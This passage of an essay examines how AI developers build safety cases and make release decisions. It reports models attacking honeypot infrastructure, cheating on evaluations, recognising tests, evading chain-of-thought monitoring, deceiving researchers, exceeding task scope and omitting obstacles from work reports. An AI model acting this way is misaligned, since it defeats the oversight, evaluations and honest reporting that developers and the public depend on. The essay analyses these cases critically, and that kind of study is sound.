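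A capable model might also do harm that no user intends. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into honeypots, decoys that reveal whether a model will attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests where it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never did.

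OpenAI does not say in its post how many tests it ran, so the strength of that clean result is unclear. More importantly, the post includes no target for the honeypots or the refusals. Readers can see that Astra did better than its predecessor, but not which results would have prevented its release.

### One threshold reached and the next one not

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the testing report that accompanies the model, Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross CB-2.

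A developer can treat a model as CB-1 as a precaution, with very little proof, but placing it below CB-2 means claiming that it lacks an ability, which is much harder to support. Anthropic acknowledges that placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. OpenAI might have described a similar degree of doubt as "cannot rule out". The difference in wording matters if only one of these phrases triggers extra safeguards.

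Anthropic again distinguished between CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

The result also depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently revised. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text focused on whether a model could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. A model like Mythos 5 might meet the old threshold but not the new one, so an assessor would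 want to see the earlier test results judged against both.

MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined the public evidence behind the same decision for a later model, Mythos 5.1. It notes that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic last introduced an automated CB-2 test with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Trials with human experts can come closer to the real danger than an automated test, but they are slow, and a company that releases a model every few weeks may have time for only a few of them.

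### A scoring choice that changes the result

Even a well-designed measurement may not settle the fourth step, which is judging whether a model meets the threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough at software and research tasks to automate AI research. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

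GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The evaluators had to decide how to score such attempts.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is below half under one scoring rule and above half under the two others:

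| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 8 of 10 | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring useful work, but it could understate the model's abilities, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative.

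METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard rule existed before the test, but that could not make up for the missing information. Nobody could have ruled out a very high level of capability from these measurements alone.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, though the trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. A safety case that cited "METR's evaluation" as evidence would need to state that the time-horizon estimate contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

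### What carries over from engineering

The safety case format suits AI models well. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues for the specific claim that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic puts the risk at "very low but not negligible", and the report excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. A reviewer can look for defeaters in this argument just as in the argument for an obstacle detector.

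Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 resembles GAMAB, the rationale that compares a new system with an accepted one. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new worrying properties, so it assessed the risk from Opus 5 as very low too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise starts from the finding that the model does not surpass the company's most capable model. This method saves work, but any error in assessing the reference model carries over to every assessment that relies on it.

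Developers can also learn from operation, as Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires of carmakers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Starting with a few employees served the same purpose as the highway manufacturer's small pilot fleet.

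Restricting a model's environment is much like restricting a car's operational design domain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on their alignment at that stage. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment, which gives OpenAI some evidence about whether the restriction holds. As a model gains broader access, the company has to rely more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

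On 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out a more ambitious aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

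### What does not carry over

The highway engineers could start from a count of collisions between human drivers. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and no careful, competent human whose rate of harm could serve as a benchmark. They can measure events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as failed refusals or attempts to leave a sandbox. To estimate a rate of severe harm from these, they would need to know how often such events lead to attacks, how often defenders stop the attacks, and how bad the remaining attacks are. The equivalent figures for false braking came from traffic data and track tests, but AI developers would have to rely on expert judgements for kinds of attack that have never happened, and experience may never correct those judgements.

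Models also change faster than evidence about them can accumulate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Infobae, the newer model was worse than its predecessor at resisting attempts to bypass its rules in early tests, so the company adjusted the limits on what it refuses. This is the same problem as a camera update that restarts the count of test hours, except that retraining can alter many behaviours at once.

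The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card on 22 September, 19 days after the release, that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Revising a poor test is sensible, but a later model's score can be compared with Astra's only if both were tested on the same version.

The greatest difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Suppose a badly behaved model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises no tests, its chance of passing all 100 is about one in 38,000, so passing them all would be strong evidence that a model does not behave this badly. If it recognises 95 of them, only the other five provide any evidence, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to 59 per cent.

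METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A fall in an AI model's bad behaviour may mean that it behaves better or that it hides more, whereas a fall in the highway system's false braking is always good news. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less.

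Developers can partly check for concealment by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This helps only while the reasoning is honest, and training that penalises what a model writes there may teach it to disguise its reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from such training. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. He expects the monitoring to become nearly useless where it matters most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

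The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not reward a model for disguising it. Developers can also make tests look more like ordinary work, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulated internal use of Codex, the company's programming tool.

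### Who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. In its November account, OpenAI says findings from these reviews "may" go to the advisory group, which suggests that some do not.

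Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on whether a model is above a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how the model affects the previous report.

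Assessing overall risk instead of applying a capability threshold has some of the advantages and drawbacks of a performance-based standard. Two models just above and just below a threshold may be almost equally dangerous, and an overall assessment can consider safeguards and how people will use each model. Anthropic had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on difficult and subjective judgements of capability. But "low overall risk" is harder for an outsider to check than a threshold. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low even though the model had reached the top of many concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was.

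thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had criticised the earlier process. He thought Anthropic was right to release that model but that its way of deciding was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it had adopted the new policy, but it still gave yes-or-no answers on chemical and biological weapons and on automated AI research. On AI research, it judged that the model was not close to substituting for its own scientists and engineers.

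Outside reviewers who want access to private information have to give up some freedom to publish. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections, along with the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. MCNAIR worked from public evidence and needed nobody's approval, but it could not examine what Anthropic had kept private. Neither reviewer had the power to hold back a release, whereas California's Department of Motor Vehicles can do so by refusing a carmaker a permit.

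Legislation has begun to affect these company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI law and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The company says it draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI.

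### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October, was not good enough to release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

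OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level only weeks before, so dangerous capability alone did not prevent a release. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of the evidence about its behaviour. It gave up a planned product in a highly competitive market, which is better evidence that its process can stop a release than any written policy.

In October, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security reports that it also meets the Critical threshold and keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Terra resisted malicious instructions hidden in its working material and was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope. That comparison shows improvement over an older model, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Terra behaves as well as Astra. The new model also costs half as much to use as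 its predecessor, and if customers use it more as a result, any remaining fault will have more chances to cause harm.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It is more dangerous if misused than GPT-6 Astra, succeeding in 53.5 per cent of attempts to run code of its choice through recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for the earlier model. It is also the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with tighter limits on cybersecurity help, and accepts that these limits obstruct some legitimate research. Before expanding its own use of the model, it introduced a central system called Control Room that can monitor and stop the model's tasks.

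GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but its reports on its work more often left out obstacles it had met. OpenAI says it is investigating why. Poor reporting was also one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presumably judged the newer model's fault to be less serious, but outsiders can't check that judgement against a stated threshold, because OpenAI said GPT-6.1 was not as good as it wanted without saying how good it had to be.
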